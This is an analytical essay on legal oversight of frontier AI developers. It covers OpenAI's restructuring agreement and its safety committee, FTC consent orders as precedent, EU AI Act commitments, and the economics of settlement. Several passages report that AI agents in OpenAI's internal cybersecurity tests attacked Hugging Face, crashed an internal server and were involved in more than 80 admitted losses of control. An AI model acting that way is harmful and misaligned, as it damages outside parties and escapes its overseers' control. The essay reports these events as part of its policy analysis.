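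Some critics feared that the deal would set a different precedent, with startups enjoying a nonprofit's tax advantages while planning to become lucrative companies later (The Markup, 2025). Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation repeated that concern after the agreement. OpenAI's restructuring shows founders that this route is possible, but it took a year of negotiation and required the company to give up some control.

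### The first year

The best evidence that the agreement's safety committee has real power comes from testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk challenged the company's restructuring. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

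Kolter's testimony is incomplete. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee requested the delays. The committee already had its authority in September 2024, so at least one delay could predate the agreement. Even so, the committee has postponed two releases, so its role goes beyond reading reports.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a gap in this protection. It began during internal testing, so a power to halt releases would not have prevented it. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could have demanded safer test environments if it had known about the problem. OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed it and resumed cybersecurity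 tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

A few part-time directors would struggle to notice such things without help. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to oversee the corporation, although paragraph 13 entitles it to staff and resources for its mission. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization", even though its committee can overrule the corporation on safety.

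The group's September 2026 review judged OpenAI's performance on twenty terms:

| Verdict | Number of terms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit keeps its controlling shares; the committee can delay releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; notice of major changes |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors |
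| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| To be determined | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; a public annual report |

Even these critics did not identify a definite breach. Their doubt about paragraph 8 rests mainly on the Hugging Face attack, and a serious safety failure doesn't prove that directors were thinking about profit. But for the eight terms rated "presumed compliant", the rating means only that the reviewers saw no sign of a violation, and the public has to trust that the attorneys general are checking.

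Paragraph 15 leaves doubt about directors' independence because it requires a majority of the corporation's directors to be independent but lets the corporation's board decide which relationships could compromise a director's judgment. The two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. OpenAI could count them as independent without breaking the agreement.

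Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met that deadline on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, calls this the bare minimum at the last minute. The criticism of the timing is a little unfair, since the appointment came about seven weeks early, but the criticism of the number is stronger. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on the corporation's board, so the nonprofit is supervising a business that most of its own directors help run.

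OpenAI had not published its first annual report by September, and it appears not to have done so by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain expected the report around the anniversary in late October. Paragraph 17 requires public reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. The board also decides what to report, as Ebrahim (2026) notes. The report is a weak check because the board controls both its timing and its contents. Two more sentences in the agreement, one setting a deadline and one specifying required contents, could have fixed both problems.

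### The suit that left the agreement out

California's November 2026 suit over the Hugging Face attack does not claim breach of the agreement. The California Attorney General did, however, name both the corporation and the nonprofit that supervises it as defendants.

The omission is understandable, even though the complaint accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, which is close to what paragraph 8 forbids. To prove a breach, California would have to show that directors made a decision and what they considered when making it. Its unfair competition claim doesn't depend on what directors were thinking and, unlike the agreement, carries civil penalties.

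The dispute also casts doubt on whether the meetings in paragraph 18 gave the state "timely information" about OpenAI's operations, as they were supposed to. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, by the state's account, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. OpenAI told CBS News that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If the state's account is accurate, a year of access to senior managers had not given it the information it most needed.

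The agreement did help California, but only by not obstructing it. The state had reserved its rights in paragraphs 23 and 28, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the 2025 agreement had settled the matter.

### Real concessions, or a strong case given up

Bonta defended his agreement with OpenAI on the day the company completed its restructuring. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had won concessions ensuring that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California. Jennings said a "long and intensive negotiation" had ensured that safety would come first.

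Some of their critics partly agreed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the company's first proposal. Its comparison shows why both descriptions are reasonable.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 proposal | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
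| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None | Approves safety decisions and appoints directors |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Roughly 9 to 19% | 26%, then worth $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold within 15 years |

By December 2026 the nonprofit had gained enough to become the biggest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). However, its right to more shares also gives it a reason to want rapid growth. Under Paragraph 8, the corporation's directors must ignore shareholders' interests when deciding safety questions, but the nonprofit that appoints them is now one of the largest shareholders.

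Whether the public gained or lost depends on what would have happened if the states had objected. If a court would have blocked the conversion, the right comparison is with the first column, and the states gave up a great deal. If OpenAI would have won in court, the right comparison is with the second column, and nearly everything in the last column is a gain.

Opponents of the conversion thought they had a strong case because OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its charitable purpose. In the *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta to act, arguing that OpenAI had allowed charitable assets to be diverted for private profit. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both officials to reject a later version of the plan on the grounds that OpenAI had been operating as a for-profit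 business since at least November 2023.

OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles. California had also declined to join Musk's suit. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the state did not see how the suit served the public interest. That position doesn't reveal what Attorney General Bonta thought of the charities' argument.

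Winning in court might also have achieved less than the first column suggests. The old nonprofit had full authority over the business on paper, but when some of its directors tried to remove Sam Altman in 2023, he stayed and several of them left. A court order preserving that structure would also have left this weakness in place. The agreement at least created duties specific enough for an attorney general to check, including a requirement that the safety chair come from outside the corporation's board.

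The agreement's wording suggests that California was concerned with more than legal merit. Six of the nine introductory clauses are about OpenAI's ties to the state, including jobs, tax revenue and office space, and the first condition keeps both headquarters there. These are understandable goals for a state official, but they have nothing to do with whether a charity may convert or whether a model is safe.

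The states won real concessions, and settling was defensible because they were not certain to win the case they gave up. Their failure to ask for more to make the concessions work is harder to defend. They could have required a majority of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the corporation's board, published the safety committee's powers, and set a date for the first report. None of these steps would have prevented OpenAI from raising money.

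California also has much less leverage now that outside investors own most of the company, because a court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner. If the offering would materially weaken the rights attached to the nonprofit's controlling shares, the attorney general would have 21 days' notice to decide whether to go to court.

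## Whether consent orders work as case law

We can learn little about the law from OpenAI's agreement with California and Delaware, because it was a one-off and the officials gave almost no legal reasons. But the FTC has accepted consent orders for decades, often from companies accused of much the same thing. If enough of those orders are consistent, companies might sensibly treat them as law, even though each one binds only the company that accepted it.

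For more than a decade, legal scholars have argued about whether consent orders work as case law, mostly in privacy and data security. The question now matters for AI too, because the FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and its privacy cases have nearly always ended in settlements.

### How the FTC makes a consent order

The process usually has five steps:

1. FTC staff investigate, normally in private. Consumers, journalists or the company itself may have alerted them to the problem.
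2. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that the company broke the law, they can bring a case. This is well short of proof. Staff draft a complaint that describes the alleged violation and an order to correct it.
3. The company decides whether to fight or settle. It can bargain over the order but not, under FTC policy, over the complaint. If it settles, it signs without admitting liability and gives up its right to have a court review the order.
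4. The commissioners vote on the agreement and publish it, usually for 30 days of public comment.
5. The commissioners make the order final. After that, the company faces civil penalties for each violation.

The order forbids the conduct in the complaint and usually imposes further terms. *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* (Villafranco and deLorimier, 2025) describes "fencing-in" terms, which prohibit conduct related to the alleged violation but different from it. Most companies must also keep records and report to the FTC, and in data security cases they often pay for an outside assessment every two years.

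Since 1995, orders the FTC issues itself have normally expired after 20 years. The agency can also file an agreed order in federal court for a judge to sign, and those orders have no automatic end date. Villafranco and deLorimier, who defend companies against the FTC, want a limit of five or ten years. Their argument is reasonable for technology, since an order the FTC wrote in 2006 around that year's software could still have been in force in early 2026.

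### The argument that settlements became a common law

Common law is law that judges build case by case, with each decision following earlier ones. Solove and Hartzog (2014) argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that the FTC's privacy settlements function as common law.

Their argument starts from the lack of a general privacy statute in the United States. Without one, the FTC was the main regulator for many companies, enforcing the promises in their privacy policies. By 2014 the agency had brought more than 170 privacy complaints, but only one had produced a judicial opinion, so anyone who wanted to know the rules had to read the settlements.

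Lawyers read the FTC's consent orders closely. Chris Wolf, who led a large firm's privacy practice, told Solove and Hartzog that he read every order as soon as it came out. Joel Winston, a former FTC official, was surprised after moving to private practice to find lawyers analyzing "literally every word of the complaint and order". Companies under investigation also cited earlier settlements when defending themselves to the agency.

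Toby Levin, a former senior attorney at the FTC, explained that the agency had too few staff to pursue every offender, so it chose cases that would send a message to similar companies. If an industry didn't seem to notice, the FTC might bring more cases or send warning letters.

Solove and Hartzog argued that the FTC settlements were consistent. FTC staff cited earlier complaints and orders in internal memos proposing new ones, and practitioners who followed the cases had noticed hardly any contradictions. Solove and Hartzog pointed out that judges, too, follow precedent largely out of custom.

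The settlements also became more demanding over time. A 2002 case involved the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised confidentiality to users of a website about its antidepressant Prozac, then accidentally revealed personal information in an email to 669 of them. The FTC faulted Eli Lilly not only for the leak but also for giving the job to an employee with no experience of the program, not training or supervising that employee properly, and not testing the program first. Another company's lawyer could turn those criticisms into a checklist. In later cases the FTC went beyond broken promises, for example by objecting to software that shared users' files publicly by default. Solove and Hartzog concluded that some standards had become specific enough to resemble rules.

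They conceded that a consent order is legally closer to a contract than to a judgment, and that the FTC doesn't have to follow its earlier orders. They also conceded that outsiders can comment on a proposed order but can't take part in the negotiations, and that terms that suit one company may be unworkable for a smaller one. They claimed only that settlements functioned like case law in practice.

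This is persuasive as an account of practical precedent. If the FTC ordered one AI developer to hire an auditor for each new model, lawyers at other developers would read the order within days, and some would advise hiring an auditor too.

### What the settlements leave out

The critics don't deny that lawyers read settlements. They object that a settlement can't tell a company where the legal line is.

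When a court decides a hard case, it has to explain which conduct broke the law and which did not, so companies learn from defendants who win as well as those who lose. Sperry (2020), in *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go*, quotes earlier work with Geoffrey Manne that found the FTC's data security settlements "entirely devoid of analysis of which facts do not lead to liability". Suppose the FTC settled with three AI developers that advertised thorough audits but gave their auditors only a week per model. A fourth developer, whose auditor spends a month, would learn that a week is risky but not whether a month is enough.

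Cases the FTC drops could help answer that question, but most of its investigations are private. The agency does publish some of the letters it sends when it closes an investigation, and its *Closing Letters* page lists 710 entries, so the criticism that dropped cases leave no record is slightly overstated. But the agency warns on that page that a decision to close may reflect its priorities or resources and that it may still act later, so a closing letter is much weaker evidence than an acquittal.

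The documents also contain little reasoning. Semendyai (2016), in *Due Process and the FTC's Fair and Reasonable Approach to Data Protection*, attributes this to what each side wants from a settlement. The company wants to protect its secrets and reputation, so it prefers vague descriptions of what it did, and the FTC wants the company to comply. Neither gains much from explaining the law to everyone else. The complaint also presents only the agency's version of events.

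Manne and his co-author Berin Szóka ran think tanks that generally favor lighter regulation, so their distrust of the FTC's methods is unsurprising. Semendyai's agreement carries more weight because he defended the agency's data security cases as constitutional and still thought its settlements were a poor guide to the law.

Solove and Hartzog saw repeated terms as a sign of precedent. Szóka and Manne (2016), however, in *The Federal Trade Commission*, called the orders "cookie-cutter" and said they had little to do with the facts of each case. Repetition does help a lawyer predict what the FTC will demand next, but an agency can repeat the same demand for 20 years without any judge agreeing that the law requires it. Fencing-in terms also deliberately cover more than the alleged violation, so a company that read an order as a statement of the law would often overestimate its duties.

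Data security orders became more specific in 2019, as Solove and Hartzog's theory would predict. The new orders required measures such as yearly staff training, encryption and systems for installing software fixes. The FTC made the change partly because a federal appeals court had struck down its vague order against LabMD, a medical laboratory. That one contested case did much to improve orders that years of settlements had left vague. Sperry notes that the new lists are only minimums, so a company could follow every item and still face a claim that its security was unreasonable. The Atlantic Council, a think tank that reviewed 47 of the FTC's data security cases, found that the newer orders still mix specific duties with general ones so that they remain applicable as technology changes.

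Critics also disagree about what should replace the settlements. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, wanted the agency to publish formal guidelines. Semendyai thought companies could look to the accepted practices of their industry, as doctors do. That was reasonable advice about data security in 2016, when any expert would have recommended a firewall. It would help frontier AI developers much less, because they have few settled practices to follow.

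### What courts have said

The leading case is *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times between 2008 and 2010, taking more than 619,000 customer records and causing over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had used no firewalls or encryption and had left default passwords in place. Wyndham refused to settle. It argued that the FTC had never issued rules on data security, so the company had no fair notice of what the law required.

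The trial court rejected that argument in 2014, partly because it thought companies could look to the FTC's earlier complaints and consent orders for guidance. An appeals court upheld the result in 2015 but was more careful about the reasons, holding that Wyndham was entitled to fair notice of what the statute required, not of how the FTC interpreted it. Any company could see that the statute called for weighing the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security.

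The appeals court thought the FTC's complaints against other companies could have helped Wyndham understand the risk it was taking, because they described those companies' security failures. But it considered consent orders "of little use" for understanding the specific requirements of the law. Semendyai points out that the court had already resolved the question of notice, so even its remarks about complaints were not essential to the decision.

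It makes sense to distinguish complaints from orders, because a complaint about advertised audits that never took place would warn other developers not to do the same, while the terms of the order would show only what one developer had accepted. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had been unfair.

Other courts have been at least as cautious. In its du Pont footnote, the Supreme Court dismissed negotiated agreements as a guide to remedies, and in 1976 an appeals court held that Beatrice Foods could not rely on the FTC's earlier consent orders in its defense.

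Private lawsuits can produce the judicial decisions that FTC settlements don't. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* makes this point about data security, noting that civil courts consider it when breach victims sue. In *Veridian Credit Union v. Eddie Bauer* (2017), a credit union sued a clothing retailer to recover its losses after hackers stole payment card data from the retailer. A federal trial court in Seattle refused to dismiss the credit union's claims for negligence and for violating Washington State's Consumer Protection Act.

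Like Maine's statute, the Washington act directs courts to the FTC's interpretations of similar federal law, but a consent order without findings gives them little interpretation to use. The Eddie Bauer ruling is also a modest precedent, because it came from a trial court at a stage when a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Still, the judge had to hear both sides and give reasons, so a retailer could learn more about its legal duties from this ruling than from most consent orders.

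### The Rytr order

Semendyai warned in 2016 that new commissioners could reverse their predecessors' judgments about what was unfair. That happened in a case involving an AI company in December 2025.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that included a tool for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC brought cases against Rytr and four other companies in a campaign called Operation AI Comply. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had used the tool to produce hundreds of reviews, and in some cases tens of thousands, that might contain false information. It argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others, and that offering the tool was unfair because it was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use.

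Rytr agreed to stop selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials. The commissioners approved the final order by 3 votes to 2 on 16 December 2024, five weeks before President Trump took office. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two dissenters, argued that under the same theory, makers of pencils, paper or printers would also be breaking the law, since people can use those products to write false advertisements.

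Trump then made Ferguson chairman. On 22 December 2025, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to cancel the Rytr order, which had lasted 53 weeks. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025) notes that Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were by then the only members of the five-seat commission. The cancellation was part of the review of past orders that the AI Action Plan required, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that it was the first under the plan.

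The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives detailed reasons. A company can be liable for supplying the means of deception in at least three situations:

- it gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they use on consumers;
- its product is inherently deceptive;
- it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The commissioners found that the 2024 complaint fit none of these. It did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one, and it acknowledged that an honest customer could use the tool to draft a real review. The unfairness theory failed because the complaint had not shown a likely injury to consumers or properly weighed the tool's benefits. The commissioners concluded that the order corrected no violation, helped nobody and burdened AI innovation.

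The legal criticism is strong, particularly on the lack of evidence that Rytr knew of any false reviews. But neither the facts nor the law had changed since the order was issued. The FTC Act lets the agency reopen an order if circumstances have changed or the public interest requires it, and the FTC relied on the public interest. Rytr consented, so nobody argued the other side. Across the two votes, three commissioners supported the case and three rejected it, and no judge considered it.

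Consent orders may not all be equally fragile. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* describes the cancellation as unusual, and the Rytr order rested on a new theory that two commissioners had opposed from the start. The same FTC leadership has continued to use consent orders against false claims about AI. Mondaq's *FTC Cracks Down On AI Model's AI Detection Claims* describes a 2025 case against Workado, which advertised that its software could detect AI-written text with 98 percent accuracy, while independent testing on general content found 53 percent. The commissioners approved the settlement 3 to 0.

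Court precedents are safer than consent orders, but they aren't permanent. From the 1980s onward, federal courts let the FTC recover consumers' money through one section of its statute, and Solove and Hartzog quoted the agency's own statement that courts had accepted this "uniformly". In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected that reading, which made decades of lower court rulings useless to the FTC. But a company had to litigate all the way to the Supreme Court to get that result, and the justices had to explain their decision, whereas the FTC dropped the Rytr order with two votes and no opposition.

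The cancellation is a better guide to the law than the order it canceled, because it contains legal reasoning. It may even be a warning to frontier developers, who monitor their models and sometimes find customers using them for fraud. A developer that keeps serving such a customer would have "reason to know" of the fraud, the element missing from the Rytr complaint. But a future commission could reject this reasoning as easily as Ferguson's commission rejected its predecessor's.

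### Terms that a frontier AI order could borrow

If the FTC or a state negotiates a settlement over the safety of a frontier model, its lawyers can adapt most of the terms they might want from earlier settlements.

| Settlement | What the government objected to | Term that could carry over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google (2011) and Facebook (2012), FTC | Misleading users about privacy | An outside professional assesses the company's program every two years |
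| Rite Aid (2023), FTC | Facial recognition that wrongly identified shoppers as likely thieves | Test the system before using it, and stop using it if the risks can't be controlled |
| Pieces Technologies (2024), Texas | Advertising a very low error rate for medical AI | Explain how the company calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor |
| Workado (2025), FTC | Advertising 98 percent accuracy | Have reliable evidence before making a claim |

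The Rite Aid order comes closest to a safety framework. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched or accused innocent customers as a result. The order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to test and monitor other automated systems that use customers' biometric information for security, and to shut them down if it couldn't control the risks. The shutdown requirement resembles the developers' promise in Seoul to hold back models that are too risky, except that violating the order carries penalties.

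Applying the Rite Aid terms to a frontier model would be harder than copying them. Rite Aid's system had already harmed identifiable customers, whereas much of the concern about frontier models involves disasters that haven't happened. The FTC would have to show that substantial injury to consumers was at least likely, and its current leaders criticized the Rytr complaint on that point.

Texas's settlement with Pieces Technologies avoids this difficulty because it concerns a claim the company made. Pieces sells AI that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination" rate (serious invented statements) of less than one in 100,000. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that this was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but for five years it must explain any such figure it advertises or have an independent auditor check its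 performance. A similar term would suit a frontier developer that claimed, say, that its safeguards block 99 percent of dangerous requests. Customers would at least learn which requests the developer tested and who counted the failures.

The Google and Facebook orders show what can go wrong with outside assessments. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC, which found the company's privacy controls effective for a period when Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained users' data. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating its order. Google's first penalty, in 2012, was $22.5 million, or about five hours of the previous year's revenue, for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser. The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord could fail as PwC did.

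### Binding commitments in Europe

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act creates something close to a consent order for frontier models. If the European Commission has serious concerns about a model's systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

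A binding commitment under the EU's AI Act has some advantages over an FTC consent order. EU law requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, and people directly affected by a decision can challenge it in the EU's courts. The penalty for breaking a commitment is less clear, because the Act provides for fines when a developer ignores a measure the Commission has requested but doesn't separately list breaking a binding commitment as a ground for fines.

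European competition law has allowed cases to be settled through negotiated commitments since 2004. In 2010 the EU's highest court considered a promise by the diamond company De Beers to stop buying rough diamonds from a Russian producer, Alrosa. It held that companies offering commitments accept that these may go beyond what the European Commission could have imposed after a full investigation. The terms of a commitment are therefore unreliable evidence of what the law requires, much as the terms of consent orders are in the United States.

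But in *Gasorba v. Repsol* (2017), the same court gave these decisions more weight than American judges usually give consent orders. It held that national courts must treat the Commission's preliminary assessment as an indication, and perhaps as initial evidence, that the conduct was unlawful. If judges extended that approach to the AI Act, the Commission's concerns about one developer's model could count against that developer in later lawsuits, and other developers would have good reason to study them.

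The European Commission has apparently not yet made any developer's commitments binding under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. Its power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began only in August 2026.

### No order on frontier model safety yet

There appears to be no American consent order on the safety of a frontier model. OpenAI's negotiated agreement with California came closest, but it concerned charitable assets and was not an order. The lawsuits that states have brought against OpenAI since June 2026 are still pending.

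The FTC's investigation is the most likely source of a first order. Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found violations or what action it might take. It has since asked the companies for marketing materials and records of security incidents, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. That request would fit a deception case, the kind of AI case that commissioners of both parties have supported.

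The form of a first order would matter almost as much as its terms. If the commissioners issued it themselves, their successors could cancel it as easily as the FTC canceled Rytr's. The FTC could instead file it in federal court, as it did with Rite Aid's. A later commission that wanted to release the developer would then have to persuade a judge.

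## Whether settlements reflect merit or bargaining power

When an agency issues the first order on a frontier model, lawyers at other developers will want to know whether its terms reflect what the company did wrong or how badly it wanted the case to end. They can't tell from the terms alone, as some simple arithmetic from the economics of litigation shows.

### The settlement range

Suppose an agency accuses a company of breaking the law. The agency's chance of winning at trial is p. If it won, the court would impose an order that would cost the company D, and we assume the order is worth D to the agency. A trial would cost the agency a and the company f, which includes lawyers' fees, lost customers, delayed investment and managers' time.

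On average, the agency would gain pD − a from a trial and the company would lose pD + f. The agency will therefore refuse terms worth less than pD − a, and the company will refuse terms that cost it more than pD + f. Both sides prefer anything in between to a trial. This is the settlement range, and its width is a + f, the total cost of the trial they avoid. If they share that saving equally, they will settle at:

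pD + (f − a)/2

The pD part depends on the merits of the case. The other part depends only on which side a trial would hurt more. Here are three examples in which D is 100:

| Company | Agency's chance of winning (p) | Agency's trial cost (a) | Company's trial cost (f) | Settlement range | Even split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 40 to 70 | 55 |
| Small | 0.5 | 2 | 42 | 48 to 92 | 70 |
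| Large, with a weaker defense | 0.65 | 10 | 20 | 55 to 85 | 70 |

The small company is cheap to sue because it can't pay for many experts and motions. A trial would also hurt it more than the large companies, because two years of litigation may scare away its lenders and customers. Its defense is as good as the first large company's, but it accepts terms that are 15 points harsher. These are the same terms that the large company with the weaker defense accepts. A competitor who saw only those two settlements might conclude that the companies had behaved equally badly.

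Knowing the costs would not be enough to infer the agency's chance of winning from a settlement, because the two sides need not split the saving evenly. If the large company settled at 70, the agency's chance could have been anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. For the small company, it could have been from 28 to 72 percent.

The difference is clearest in very weak cases. If the agency had only a 5 percent chance of winning, it would expect to lose money by suing the large company, so the company could ignore the threat. Suing the small company would still be worthwhile, and an even split would produce a settlement of 25, five times what a court would impose on average.

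### Unequal resources and repeat litigants

The best-known objection to settlement is essentially about the (f − a)/2 part of the formula. Fiss (1984) argued in *Against Settlement* that treating a settlement as a prediction of the trial's outcome wrongly assumes that the two parties are roughly equal. The poorer party may be unable to gather enough information to predict the outcome, or may need money so urgently that it accepts too little. It may also be unable to pay for a trial, in which case the richer party can reduce its offer by the amount the poorer party saves by settling.

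Fiss was thinking mainly of poor plaintiffs, such as an injured worker suing a large corporation. When the FTC pursues a startup, the defendant is the weaker side, but the same reasoning applies. Fiss conceded that money influences trials too, because it buys better lawyers. But a judge can at least ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to give their views, none of which happens in a private negotiation.

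He also doubted that officials could give lasting consent on the public's behalf. In March 1984 the Justice Department announced that it would support white city employees in Birmingham, Alabama, who were challenging an affirmative action policy. The policy came from a consent decree that the same division had negotiated.

Fiss thought settlement was most troubling when the parties had unequal wealth, when nobody clearly had authority to consent, when a court would have to supervise the result, or when society needed an authoritative interpretation of the law. A case about a frontier model could easily meet all four conditions. The last matters most to other developers, because no court has yet said what precautions a company must take before it tests a model that can break into computer systems.

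Bargaining power can come from repeated litigation as well as from money. Galanter's 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which he described as speculative, distinguished "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, from "repeat players", such as insurers and prosecutors, who handle many similar cases. Both care about the result of a case, but a repeat player also cares about the legal rule it might create. A repeat player can settle the cases that would probably produce an unfavorable rule and fight those that would probably produce a good one, so the decided cases gradually come to favor repeat players.

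The formula can include this concern. Suppose losing to the large company would create a precedent that cost the agency 40 in later cases. The agency has a 50 percent chance of losing, so the risk makes a trial worth 20 less to the agency. The settlement range becomes 20 to 70, and an even split falls from 55 to 45. The company gets better terms even though its defense is no stronger. If the company were worried about precedent instead, the even split would rise to 65.

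Galanter's evidence for this was suggestive at best. The federal government appealed only about a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of its appeals, but appellants there generally won about two-thirds of the time, so its selectiveness seems to have raised its win rate only a little.

In a footnote, Galanter assumed that settlements don't serve as precedents, but mentioned hearing that they do to some extent among lawyers who handle car accidents. If AI settlements become practical precedents in the same way, a large developer will have a reason to resist terms it could easily afford, because the FTC may ask for them again.

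### Which disputes reach a judge

The cases that courts decide are unusual too, as George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, so they are an imperfect substitute if settlements are unreliable evidence of merit. Klerman and Lee reviewed how well the 1984 article's claims have held up in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

In Priest and Klein's model, each side estimates how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal line, and each makes some error. A case goes to trial when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant. Leaving aside the cost of negotiating, the condition is:

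plaintiff's estimate of p − defendant's estimate of p > (a + f)/D

The two estimates must differ by more than 30 percentage points for the large company and more than 44 for the small one.

An example from Klerman and Lee shows why close cases are the most likely to reach a judge. If the plaintiff thinks the conduct was exactly on the legal line, it will put its chance of winning at 50 percent. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation more favorable to itself will put that chance at 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, so the large company would go to trial and the small one would settle. If both sides think the conduct was well within the law, the same difference might produce estimates of 2.2 and 0.1 percent. The gap is only about 2 points, so neither company would go to trial.

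Priest and Klein are best known for predicting that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials if both sides had equal stakes and predicted outcomes very accurately. Most studies have found win rates other than 50 percent. Priest and Klein also thought that about 99 percent of American cases settled, but Klerman and Lee put the figure at around two-thirds, because judges dispose of many other cases without a trial.

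The evidence supports the broader claim that tried cases differ from settled ones much better, though the direction of the difference varies. Experts who reviewed medical malpractice files found that 10 percent of the claims involving real errors had gone to trial, compared with 23 percent of the others. The stronger claims had mostly settled. In thirteenth-century England, judges for a time sent criminal cases to a jury even after the parties had settled. Juries found 37 percent of those defendants guilty, compared with 82 percent in cases that had not settled, so the weaker claims were the ones that had settled. A study of New York City injury cases found almost no difference between the average settlement and the expected award at trial.

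A developer therefore can't assume that companies settle because they are guilty, or that the agency settles because its case is weak. It also can't treat the first AI case to be decided as typical, because the outcome will probably have been unusually uncertain and the company will probably have had enough money to fight.

### How merit still affects the terms

Defenders of settlement reply that the parties bargain "in the shadow of the law", meaning that they negotiate with the likely verdict in mind. The formula supports them, since every 10-point increase in the agency's chance of winning makes the terms 10 points harsher if costs stay the same. Merit therefore affects every settlement, and an observer who could compare companies with similar resources would learn something about the merits of their cases.

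Another reply is only partly right: agencies have too few staff to waste on weak cases, so the companies that settle have probably broken the law. An agency that wants the most from its budget will choose cases that are strong or cheap to bring. Suing the small company is worth 48 to the agency after costs, while suing a large company with a slightly weaker defense (p = 0.55) is worth only 45. The agency would do better to sue the small company, although its case against the large one is stronger.

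The company's decision to accept can also be informative, because the company usually knows more than the agency about what happened. Klerman and Lee describe models in which the defendants most likely to lose accept an offer and the others fight. Suppose the agency offers every company the same terms, which cost 70. The large company will accept only if it thinks the agency has at least a 50 percent chance of winning, while the small company needs to think the chance is only 28 percent or more. A settlement with a large developer is therefore better evidence of wrongdoing than an identical settlement with a startup, unless the large developer has another strong reason to avoid a trial.

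Judges also review some settlements before they take effect. Under the Tunney Act of 1974, a judge must decide whether a settlement of a federal antitrust suit is in the public interest. Fiss thought the law gave judges almost no guidance. He also thought any such review suffers because, once the parties have agreed, both want the judge to approve the deal and neither has a reason to point out its flaws.

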